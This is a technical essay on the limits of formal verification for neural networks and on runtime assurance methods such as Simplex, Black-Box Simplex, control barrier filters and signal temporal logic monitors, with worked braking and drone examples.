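Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 remained unsettled. Running those alone, one after another, would take one machine almost 35 days and produce no answers.

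A perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most the percentage in the last column. For the standard network at 8/255, certified accuracy could rise from 35.49% to at most 36.83%. The network classifies another 20% of the images correctly but has a counterexample near each of them, so no verifier could certify those images. Most of the shortfall at this radius comes from the network and its training. The network also misclassifies 43% of unmodified images, in a dataset on which ordinary networks have long exceeded 90% accuracy.

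The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 is both correct and robust on somewhere between 60.28% and 74.61% of images. It is more accurate than the narrower network on unmodified images and may be more robust, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. A developer who chose between the two by certified accuracy would pick the narrower network, which is easier to verify but may not be better.

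Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the contest, including 18 that had exceeded the 1,000-second limit. The contest's time limits were shorter on average. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 33.

### What complexity theory still rules out

The proof that verification is NP-complete relies on networks that encode logic puzzles. In a 3-SAT puzzle, one has to make each of a list of clauses true, such as "a or b or not c", by choosing which variables are true. To turn the puzzle into a network, let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above can then become

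ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of zeros and ones makes all these ReLUs return 0.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every input to 1/2 makes every clause's ReLU return 0, whatever the puzzle. The network therefore needs additional ReLUs that detect such values. With these in place, searching for a counterexample is the same as searching for a solution to the puzzle. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would thus also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

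*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this hardness result to networks with only one hidden layer and one output. Some algorithms, including simplex, are slow on specially constructed problems but fast once the numbers contain small random errors. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) presents evidence that randomness in the weights of trained networks does not generally make verification fast in the same way, even for networks with one hidden layer whose ReLUs each have at most three inputs.

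These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 contest encodes 100 random 3-SAT problems as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 100.

The usual answer to how slow the worst case must be relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was, roughly, that each additional variable in a 3-SAT puzzle multiplies the necessary time by a fixed factor. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Several lower bounds for network verification assume the hypothesis.

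Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, derived such bounds for a simple method. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it is a linear function. A verifier can go through the regions one by one and solve a linear problem in each. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n ReLUs, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to

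n^(kd).

For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, this formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Verifiers that answer ACAS Xu queries in seconds handle huge numbers of regions at once, so the formula is a poor predictor of their running times.

Assuming the hypothesis, Froese and colleagues showed that this simple method was essentially optimal in the worst case. The exponent had to grow in proportion to d for a fixed number of layers, and in proportion to the number of layers for a fixed d. Under the same assumption, they derived similar bounds for approximating a network's largest output and for computing its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. The refutation of the hypothesis leaves all these claims of optimality without support, but they could still be true. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a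 faster verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle can make the problem much larger.

Froese and colleagues' other results don't depend on the hypothesis. They proved that even approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, any method that is fast on every network must give very loose bounds on some of them. They also showed that d can't be removed from the exponent if a weaker, standard assumption in complexity theory holds, and the refutation leaves that assumption open. No complete verifier can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, but nobody has proved that the worst case takes exponential time, and the hypothesis that would have implied this has been refuted.

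### From the proved model to the running program

A proof concerns a mathematical function, while a product runs a program. Many verification algorithms assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The difference can be decisive, as in this small network:

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

With real numbers, y equals x whenever x is between 0.6 and 1, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.6. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000. The program then outputs y = 0 and violates the property, even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

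Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was complete in theory. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but an attacker could build one. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verification can also fail without tampering. They found altered images that a trained network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared it robust to those alterations.

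Such failures occur when the margin is tiny. A verifier can guard against them by requiring the margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, but it will then be unable to complete some proofs.

Rounding also makes results depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip and the software version, and sometimes from one run to the next. The same weights and input can then give slightly different outputs, so a proof for one order may not hold for another.

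The contest's organisers faced this problem when judging counterexamples. They fixed the software versions and used an ordinary processor for the reference run, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may still count on one implementation and not on another.

Conversion is another source of differences. Most verifiers read networks in a file format called ONNX, so developers must first convert their trained networks. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the verifier then proves a property of the converted network. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence and refers readers to software libraries for details of several operations. A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related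 systems.

Developers often convert a network before deploying it, for example by rounding its weights to 8-bit integers so that it runs on a small chip. The converted network computes a different function, so a proof about the original applies to it only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The contest deducts 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Eight of the thirteen verifiers still received penalties on the main track for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one.

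An invalid counterexample does little harm, because running the network once exposes it. A false proof is more dangerous, and the organisers usually notice one only if another verifier finds a real counterexample. SobolBox, for example, treats the network as a black box. It tries many inputs, searches further around those that give the most extreme outputs, and may report that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these reports unsound. The organisers still gave it full credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu, because they compare verifiers' answers and don't check the reasoning behind them.

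The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by including counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

### New weights need new proofs

A proof applies only to one set of weights, and even a short round of additional training can change almost all of them. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the unsettled queries alone would take more than 16 days on one machine each time the developer repeated the certification. Many machines can share the work, so repeating it is feasible, but it is a lot of computation for a network that changes every few weeks.

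Some of the verification done on the old network may be reusable. Suppose a verifier has shown that the old network's margin is at least m throughout a region, and that no score in the new network differs from the old one by more than δ there. The new margin is then at least m − 2δ, and if this is positive, the new network is robust throughout the same region.

The difficulty is to find a small enough δ. Athavale and colleagues build on a method by Teuber and colleagues that tracks the difference between two networks through the layers. If one network multiplies its signals x by W₁ and the other multiplies its signals y by W₂, the difference is

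W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y.

After a small update, both terms on the right tend to be small. Bounding each network separately and then subtracting the ranges would give a looser bound, because the ranges can be wide even if the networks are identical. The method therefore suits minor updates and conversions better than full retraining, which can produce very different weights.

### Guarantees from sampling

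Randomised smoothing gives up certainty to handle much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method takes any classifier f and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often for these noisy copies.

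Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of an image. If someone changes the image by a distance r, the noisy copies of the new image still resemble those of the old one, so the share of "cat" answers can't drop suddenly. It remains at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. As long as this is more than one half, g still answers "cat". That is the case whenever

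r < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, g is robust up to a distance of about 1.16. The formula doesn't involve the size or structure of f.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples, often 100,000 for one image. It then uses a lower bound on p that is correct with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The other 0.1% is the chance that the samples were misleading. If the bound is correct, the guarantee covers every change within the radius.

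Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove most of the noise before classification. Their networks had hundreds of millions of weights, far more than those in the certified-training experiments.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because smoothing uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, a distance of 0.5 lets every value change by only about a third of one brightness step, or a few values change by more. The guarantee also applies to g, so the product has to run f many times for every image, which may take too long for a car that must react within a tenth of a second.

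Two verifiers in the 2026 contest, NNV and n2v, offer another probabilistic method, conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to predict the range of a network's outputs. NNV's developers say that this method works better on large networks. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because the probability applies to inputs drawn at random and so doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst input.

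### Networks designed for verification

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by design, for example by constraining every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. No score can then change by more than the input does, so if the top score leads the next by m, the answer stays the same for every input change smaller than m/2. A single run of the network gives both the answer and the radius within which it can't change, without any search. In an ordinary network, computing the exact Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of output change to input change) is NP-hard, and multiplying separate bounds for the layers usually gives a figure too large to be useful.

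Input-convex networks are another example. Their output is a convex function of the input, so its graph never has two separate valleys. Froese and colleagues show that one version of the Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time for these networks.

These designs are fast because they exclude functions that an ordinary network could learn. A convex function may suit a simple controller, but a pedestrian detector has to recognise people in many unrelated poses and settings. Limits on how quickly the scores can change are less restrictive but also tend to reduce accuracy on difficult images. A developer whose network is already in service would have to design and train a replacement to use any of these designs.

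## How does runtime assurance contain a component that nobody has verified?

When a network is too large to verify, a developer can instead limit what its outputs can do. The best-known way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s and Sha described again in a 2001 article. According to Crenshaw (2008), Simplex combines two controllers so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

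*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. When the fast program finishes, another check goes through the list once to confirm that it is sorted. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct even when the fast program fails.

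This works because a finished list is easy to check. A steering command is much harder to check, and a car can't undo one it has carried out. Simplex therefore uses the easier test of whether the system would still be recoverable after the command.

### The parts of a Simplex system

The untrusted controller runs the machine in normal operation. It may contain a neural network, and nobody has to know how it works. The fallback is a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify. A runtime monitor measures the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and applies a rule that determines whether a switch passes on the untrusted controller's commands or the fallback's.

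Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced. The secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

A fallback can also be much simpler. Yang and Wang suggest an emergency stop for a car or, in less critical situations, a lower speed and a longer following distance.

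### When to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor measures the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback is full braking at 8 m/s².

A rule that switched only when the car would otherwise hit the obstacle before the next check would be useless, because braking would start about 2 metres away and the car would hit it at about 19 m/s. Foo, in slides on Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, likewise says that nobody can prevent a collision by stopping a car just before it hits the wall.

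The rule has to leave enough room to brake after the worst command the network could give before the next check. For this car, that is an acceleration of 2 m/s². In 0.1 seconds the car would travel

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

20.2² / (2 × 8) = 25.50 m.

The network can therefore keep control until the next check only if the gap is more than about 27.5 metres. With a gap of 27.6 metres, the worst command would leave 25.59 metres, and the car could still stop with 9 centimetres to spare. With a gap of 27.4 metres, the worst command would leave 25.39 metres, which is 11 centimetres too little, so the fallback has to start at once. It stops the car 2.4 metres from the obstacle.

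For a gap g, speed v, time between checks T, worst-case acceleration a and braking b, the network may keep control if

g > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The same safety argument applies at each check. Suppose the gap is at least the braking distance now. If the rule permits the network to continue, the gap will still be at least the braking distance at the next check, whatever the network does. If the rule doesn't permit this, the fallback brakes, and the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount until the car stops. Either way, the car doesn't hit the obstacle.

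This argument doesn't depend on the network's size, weights or training, so the threshold is 27.5 metres whether the network has a hundred weights or a hundred billion. The threshold does depend on the time between checks, and with one check per second it would be 51.25 metres.

Machines with more variables need a more general method. As Foo explains, Sha describes the limits on such a machine as the flat faces of a shape in the space of all its possible states. One face might represent the highest permitted engine speed. The recovery region is the part of this shape from which the fallback can keep the machine within every limit from then on.

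Engineers can find such a region with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state whose value never rises while the fallback is in control. In Sha's design, the states where this value is below a chosen level form an ellipsoid. If the fallback takes over inside the ellipsoid, the machine stays inside it. Engineers therefore look for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits and switch to the fallback at its boundary. The limits form a shape with flat faces, and an ellipsoid can't fill its corners, so the fallback will sometimes take over when the machine could safely have continued.

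### What engineers still have to prove

| Part | What engineers must establish | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It measures the state accurately enough and applies the rule correctly | Gap and speed are right |
| Switch | It always works in time, whatever the network does | The network can't keep control of the brakes |
| Fallback | It keeps the machine safe from every state in the recovery region | Full braking stops the car within the gap |
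| Model of the machine | The real machine behaves as the calculation assumes | Braking is at least 8 m/s² and acceleration at most 2 m/s² |

Sha adds that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the switch or the fallback. When these programs share a computer, a crash or an endless loop in one can stop the others.

Engineers have to know what the car can do in response to the network's worst command, which they work out from the car's physics. They don't have to prove anything about the network's accuracy or robustness, or even that it always produces an answer.

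It is easy to overlook that the proof depends on the model of the machine. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the threshold should be 42.8 metres. A car that still used 27.5 metres would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s, even though every step of the original proof is correct.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, turns the general argument for Simplex into a machine-checked proof. They wrote the proof in PVS, a program that checks every step. Their model combines software decisions with continuous motion, and it leaves the untrusted controller undefined apart from limits such as a maximum speed.

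They proved that the whole system is safe if three conditions hold:

1. The system starts in a safe state, from which either the untrusted controller may run or the fallback can take over.
2. From any safe state, the system stays safe while the untrusted controller runs under the monitor. Whenever the switching rule calls for the fallback, the fallback can take over.
3. Once the fallback has taken over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

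A design that later returns control to the untrusted controller also needs a proof that the switching rule permits the return when it happens.

Slagel and colleagues applied the theorem to three drone scenarios. In one, two drones fly straight towards each other, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. They must always be more than a distance D apart, either along the direction of flight or sideways. With a sideways acceleration A, moving a distance D takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the drones approach each other at up to twice their top speed V. With a time τ between checks, the untrusted controller may therefore keep control only while the gap is more than

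D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

For a distance of 18 metres, an acceleration of 4 m/s², a top speed of 15 m/s and a check every 0.1 seconds, this comes to 111 metres.

In another scenario, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they had to add an upper limit on the time between checks, the kind of condition that testing can easily miss.

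However, the paper's switching distance for this scenario appears to contain a mistake. In one example, a follower that can brake at 5 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s, with a check every 0.1 seconds. The follower can gain 1 metre before the next check and 10 metres while it brakes, so it needs 11 metres beyond the minimum separation. The printed formula gives 9.975 metres. This may only be a misprint, but a machine-checked proof covers only the formula in the proof file, and an engineer who copied the printed one would build an unsafe switch.

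### Writing rules that involve time

The car's switching rule compares two numbers at one moment. Many other requirements concern how signals change over time, and signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating them. Yang and Wang use it to write their rule that the detector's confidence in a nearby pedestrian must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8)).

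G means "always", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". F with its two numbers means "at some moment between 0 and 0.1 seconds from now, inclusive".

In one of Yang and Wang's simulations, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian. The detector's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the frame rate:

| Frame | Confidence | Time at 20 frames a second | Time at 30 frames a second |
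|---|---|---|---|
| First low frame | 0.6 | 0 s | 0 s |
| Second low frame | 0.6 | 0.05 s | 0.033 s |
| Third low frame | 0.6 | 0.10 s | 0.067 s |
| Recovery | 0.95 | 0.15 s | 0.100 s |

At 20 frames a second, the confidence stays at 0.6 for the whole 0.1 seconds after the first low frame, which violates the rule. At 30 frames a second, it recovers exactly at the end of the permitted time, which satisfies the rule. A millisecond's delay in the frame where it recovers would violate the rule. The detector makes the same three errors in all these cases.

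In their experiments, Yang and Wang used a different rule, which requires confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames in which the pedestrian is within 30 metres. Three low-confidence frames violate this rule only if the pedestrian is in range for fewer than 30 frames.

A monitor can also compute the margin by which a formula holds. The margin of "conf > 0.8" is the confidence minus 0.8. For F, the monitor takes the largest margin in the permitted time, and for G it takes the smallest over the whole trace. After the first low frame, the margin is −0.2 at 20 frames a second and 0.15 at 30. A negative margin means a violation, and a small positive one can serve as an early warning.

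Margins are harder to interpret when a formula combines different units. If the pedestrian were 29.9 metres away, the violation at 20 frames a second would have a margin of only −0.1, because the rule would no longer apply if the pedestrian were 0.1 metres further away. This −0.1 is in metres, while the −0.2 was a difference in confidence, so engineers have to rescale the signals before they can choose a sensible warning level.

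The monitor needs little computation or memory. For each new frame, it does a fixed amount of work per comparison in the formula. It stores only the frames within the permitted time, or three frames at 20 frames a second and four at 30. Yang and Wang's monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time and under one megabyte of memory.

The more serious problem is delay, since the monitor can't report a violation until the 0.1 seconds are over. Suppose the car in the braking example relied on this rule to start braking. With another 0.1 seconds until the next decision, it could travel for 0.2 seconds before the brakes came on. It would then need 30.05 metres to stop, slightly more than the 30 metres at which the rule begins to apply, so the threshold would have to be larger for a car at this speed.

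### Correcting single commands

When Simplex switches, it takes all control from the network, while a safety filter changes only the commands that would be unsafe. Zheng and colleagues call this filtering "shielding" and suggest combining it with switching, so that the filter corrects small problems and the fallback takes over in serious ones.

If the system has a finite number of states, a program can construct a shield in advance. The program starts with all the states that aren't failures, then repeatedly removes any state where every available action could lead to a failure or to a removed state, until there are none left to remove. Every remaining state has at least one safe action, and during operation the shield blocks any unsafe action.

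Speeds and distances vary continuously, so there are too many states to list. A control barrier function h solves this by assigning each state a number that is at least zero wherever the system is safe. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The number h can fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. Out of the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to what the network requested.

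For the car, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, g − v²/(2b). Working out dh/dt shows that the filter permits an acceleration u only if

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Highest permitted acceleration | Gap if γ = 1 per second | Gap if γ = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 50 m | 27.5 m |
| 0 m/s² | 45 m | 27 m |
| −4 m/s² (half braking) | 35 m | 26 m |
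| −8 m/s² (full braking) | 25 m | 25 m |

A filter with a small γ intervenes early and gently, while one with a large γ waits longer and then brakes hard, much like the switch in Simplex. The formula also assumes that the filter can adjust the command continuously. A filter that runs every 0.1 seconds needs extra distance, for the same reason as before.

### Black-Box Simplex

A filter based on a control barrier function must solve an optimisation problem at each step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues warn in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that this problem may have no solution, or that the computer may fail to find a good one. Either failure would make the method unsafe.

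The original Simplex has a different difficulty, which is that someone has to build a fallback and prove it safe. Mehmood and colleagues explain that a standard calculation can do this if the machine and its limits are linear, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds that most methods for constructing safe controllers scale poorly to systems with many variables, because the number of states to consider grows too quickly.

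The Black-Box Simplex architecture doesn't need a verified fallback. It checks one plan at a time:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A planner, which is also unverified, adds further commands to make a complete plan. The plan must end in a way that stays safe indefinitely, such as with the car at a standstill.
3. A verified checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the checker stores it, and the machine carries out its first command.
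4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the plan already in store.

For the car, a plan could be "follow the network's command for 0.1 seconds, then brake until the car stops". The checker can be less cautious than a rule that assumes the worst, because it simulates the network's actual command. If the network is already braking at 4 m/s², the plan is safe with a gap of just 26 metres.

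The system can be proved safe because it always has a safe plan to follow, even if the controller and the planner both fail. It starts with a safe plan stored, and the checker replaces that plan only with another safe one. After the system carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe.

A checker could also guarantee safety by rejecting every new plan, but the system would then never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that the untrusted controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave some way to stay safe, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real planners and checkers will fall short of these conditions, so they will sometimes override safe commands.

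The main test used groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. They started evenly spaced around a circle, and the untrusted controller sent them all straight across it, so they would have collided in the middle. The planner used the ACAS Xu networks, whose advice Mehmood and colleagues extended from two aircraft to many. The checker required all aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

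| Aircraft | Closest distance with ACAS Xu alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the smaller distance is the better result because the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed their paths only as much as necessary. With 15 aircraft, they flew in a pattern roughly like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

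Mehmood and colleagues point out that proofs about the ACAS Xu networks don't imply that the aircraft will avoid each other. One reason is that an aircraft has to roll before it can turn, so it doesn't follow the networks' advice immediately.

The checker's work depends on the size of the physical system. Fifteen aircraft with 16 variables each give 240 variables. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another would be less than four times faster. The system chose new commands every two seconds, which would leave time to simulate only about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle took almost two minutes. A real system would need to simulate the aircraft in parallel or use a faster program. A slow checker wouldn't make the system unsafe, because the system always has a stored plan to fall back on,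 but it would override the untrusted controller more often.

Another reason I would be more cautious about the F-16 guarantee is that the checker simulated one exact future, without wind or sensor errors. To allow for these, it would have to compute every state the aircraft could reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for seven simple robots with 28 variables in total, but they describe the computation as intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the 15 aircraft.

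### The aviation standard

Engineers who want to use runtime assurance in an aircraft can follow ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which mainly concerns drones. ASTM, a standards organisation, lists the 2021 edition as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, have described the thinking behind the revision.

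The standard uses the same parts as Simplex and adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and the fallback use it. For example, it can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees or compare readings from several sensors.

Designers have to define two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, runtime assurance has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback early enough to prevent this. In the braking example, the outer limit is contact with the obstacle, and the inner one is the gap of 27.5 metres. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

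They must also identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and at least one fallback can deal with it. The system may not rely on the protection outside those conditions. For example, a collision monitor that works only in daylight doesn't protect an aircraft at night, however good the fallback is.

For ordinary operation, the standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing rapid switching back and forth. The car could easily switch this way if the network regained control as soon as the gap rose slightly above 27.5 metres, because the car might then accelerate and trigger the brakes again. The standard also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

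Under the standard, a safety assessment determines how thoroughly engineers must check the monitor, switch and fallback. They can use accepted engineering methods for these checks, so an aircraft can comply without a formal proof like the one Slagel and colleagues produced.

Runtime assurance lets developers update an untrusted neural network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Unlike a proof of local robustness, the car's switching distance remains valid after retraining, as long as the car, its sensors and its brakes don't change.

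The standard's main example is a system that flies on US Air Force F-16s. It monitors the aircraft's path, and when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over and pulls it away. Control then returns to the pilot, who is the untrusted component in this example.

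## Which requirements can each approach express?

Yang and Wang object to proofs about networks on grounds of both scale and expressiveness. They are largely right about scale for the big networks that process street scenes, but only partly right about expressiveness. Monitoring rules can cover deadlines, sequences of events and the movement of a car, none of which appear in a query about a single network call. But a verifier can check how a network would behave on inputs that never arrive, which a monitor can't do by observing the running system.

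### Three families of network properties

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people try to prove about networks into three families.

| Family | Examples | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Local robustness; a compressed network answers almost like the original | Small regions around known inputs |
| Hyperproperties | Global robustness; two networks agree everywhere | All possible inputs |
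| Domain-specific | ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | Ranges of measurements that engineers choose |

Domain-specific properties come closest to what passengers care about, but they require inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as a distance or an angle. A single pixel value isn't, so work on image networks relies heavily on geometric properties. In all three families, a property is a condition on the inputs and outputs of a fixed number of network calls.

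### What developers can write in VNN-LIB

Developers usually write these properties in VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual contest. A query describes a counterexample to the property. To prove that a network will keep classifying a photograph as "cat", the developer lists the permitted range of every input value and asks the verifier for an input within those ranges on which some other class scores at least as high.

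VNN-LIB 1.0 was cumbersome. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with fewer than 800 input values, where local robustness takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. More seriously, a query could refer to only one call of one network.

Consider a small network that receives the gap g to an obstacle and the car's speed v, and returns a braking strength f(g, v). It should never brake less hard because the obstacle is closer or the car is faster:

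if g′ ≤ g and v′ ≥ v, then f(g′, v′) ≥ f(g, v).

This property is called monotonicity. A counterexample consists of two inputs, so the query has to refer to two calls. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, showed how to fit such requirements into an ordinary query. They place two copies of the network side by side and add a few neurons in front, which sort any two values into the smaller and the larger. Ordinary ReLUs can do this, because

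max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

A layer after the copies subtracts one output from the other. The result is a single larger network, and the verifier only has to prove that its output is never negative.

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), when networks are merged in this way, the verifier can't transfer bounds from one copy to the other, and the merged file differs from the one in the product. Version 2.0 of the language, announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), makes merging unnecessary because a query can declare several networks and mark one as an exact copy of another, or as having the same structure with different weights. A query can also refer to values in hidden layers. The writer of a query has to specify the type of number, and the standard defines mathematically what each query means.

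Every benchmark on the main track of the 2026 contest came with a version 2.0 query. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers could handle most of these queries and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they didn't support.

The new version still cannot express some requirements. A query tests whether any inputs satisfy a list of assertions, which may add, subtract, multiply and compare the networks' values. The number of network calls is fixed, and the assertions cannot use "always" or "eventually" or combine "for every" with "there is". For example, a bank might want every refused loan applicant to have some realistic change in income that would lead to approval. A counterexample would be an applicant for whom all such changes fail, but a query can list only a fixed number of changes.

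### The embedding gap

A richer query language doesn't solve the problem that queries concern numbers while requirements concern aircraft, roads and people. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. In their description, a function e converts real-world quantities into the network's input numbers, and a function u converts the output numbers back into something meaningful. A proof about the whole program then has three parts:

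1. The network has a certain property in terms of raw numbers.
2. Any network with that property, combined with e and u, meets a requirement in meaningful terms.
3. Any component that meets that requirement makes the whole program meet its specification.

A network verifier supplies only part 1. Suppose the braking network must brake fully whenever the gap is below 27.5 metres. The software scales gaps from 0 to 200 metres into numbers from −1 to 1, so the network receives a gap of g metres as g/100 − 1, and the developer proves the property for all inputs below −0.725. If somebody later fits a different sensor and rescales the input to cover 0 to 160 metres, the proof is still correct, but it covers only gaps below 22 metres.

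The conversion can also admit meaningless inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the software encodes as 0 or 1. Verification takes much more computation if it treats the two values as separate cases and there are many such inputs, so developers usually allow every value in between. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, a value that can never occur.

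Vehicle, a specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, lets developers write the conversions into the specification. It can also pass a proven network property to the proof assistant Agda, where developers can prove properties of the larger program.

For a camera, e is the whole process that turns a street into an image, and nobody can write that down as a formula. Defining "pedestrian" is a more basic problem, because a camera can record the same pixels from a person and from a life-size photograph of one on the side of a bus. The correct answers differ, so no formula over the pixels of one image can be right both times. Even without such cases, the formula would have to cover people in every pose, coat and kind of light, including those half hidden behind a parked van. The closest anyone has come to such a formula is a trained detector, and using one as the specification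 would only compare one network's mistakes with another's.

Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they change over time, rather than pixels. Monitoring rules can use these terms directly if another part of the system supplies the information about the objects.

### What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A monitor has only the trace so far, and what that trace can show depends on the kind of requirement. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds on a standard division of requirements on single runs into safety and liveness. A safety property, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", forbids a bad event. Any violation shows up within a finite time, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property, such as "the car eventually reaches its destination", requires a good event that always remains possible.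 However long the car has been stuck in traffic, it could still arrive. Every requirement on single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

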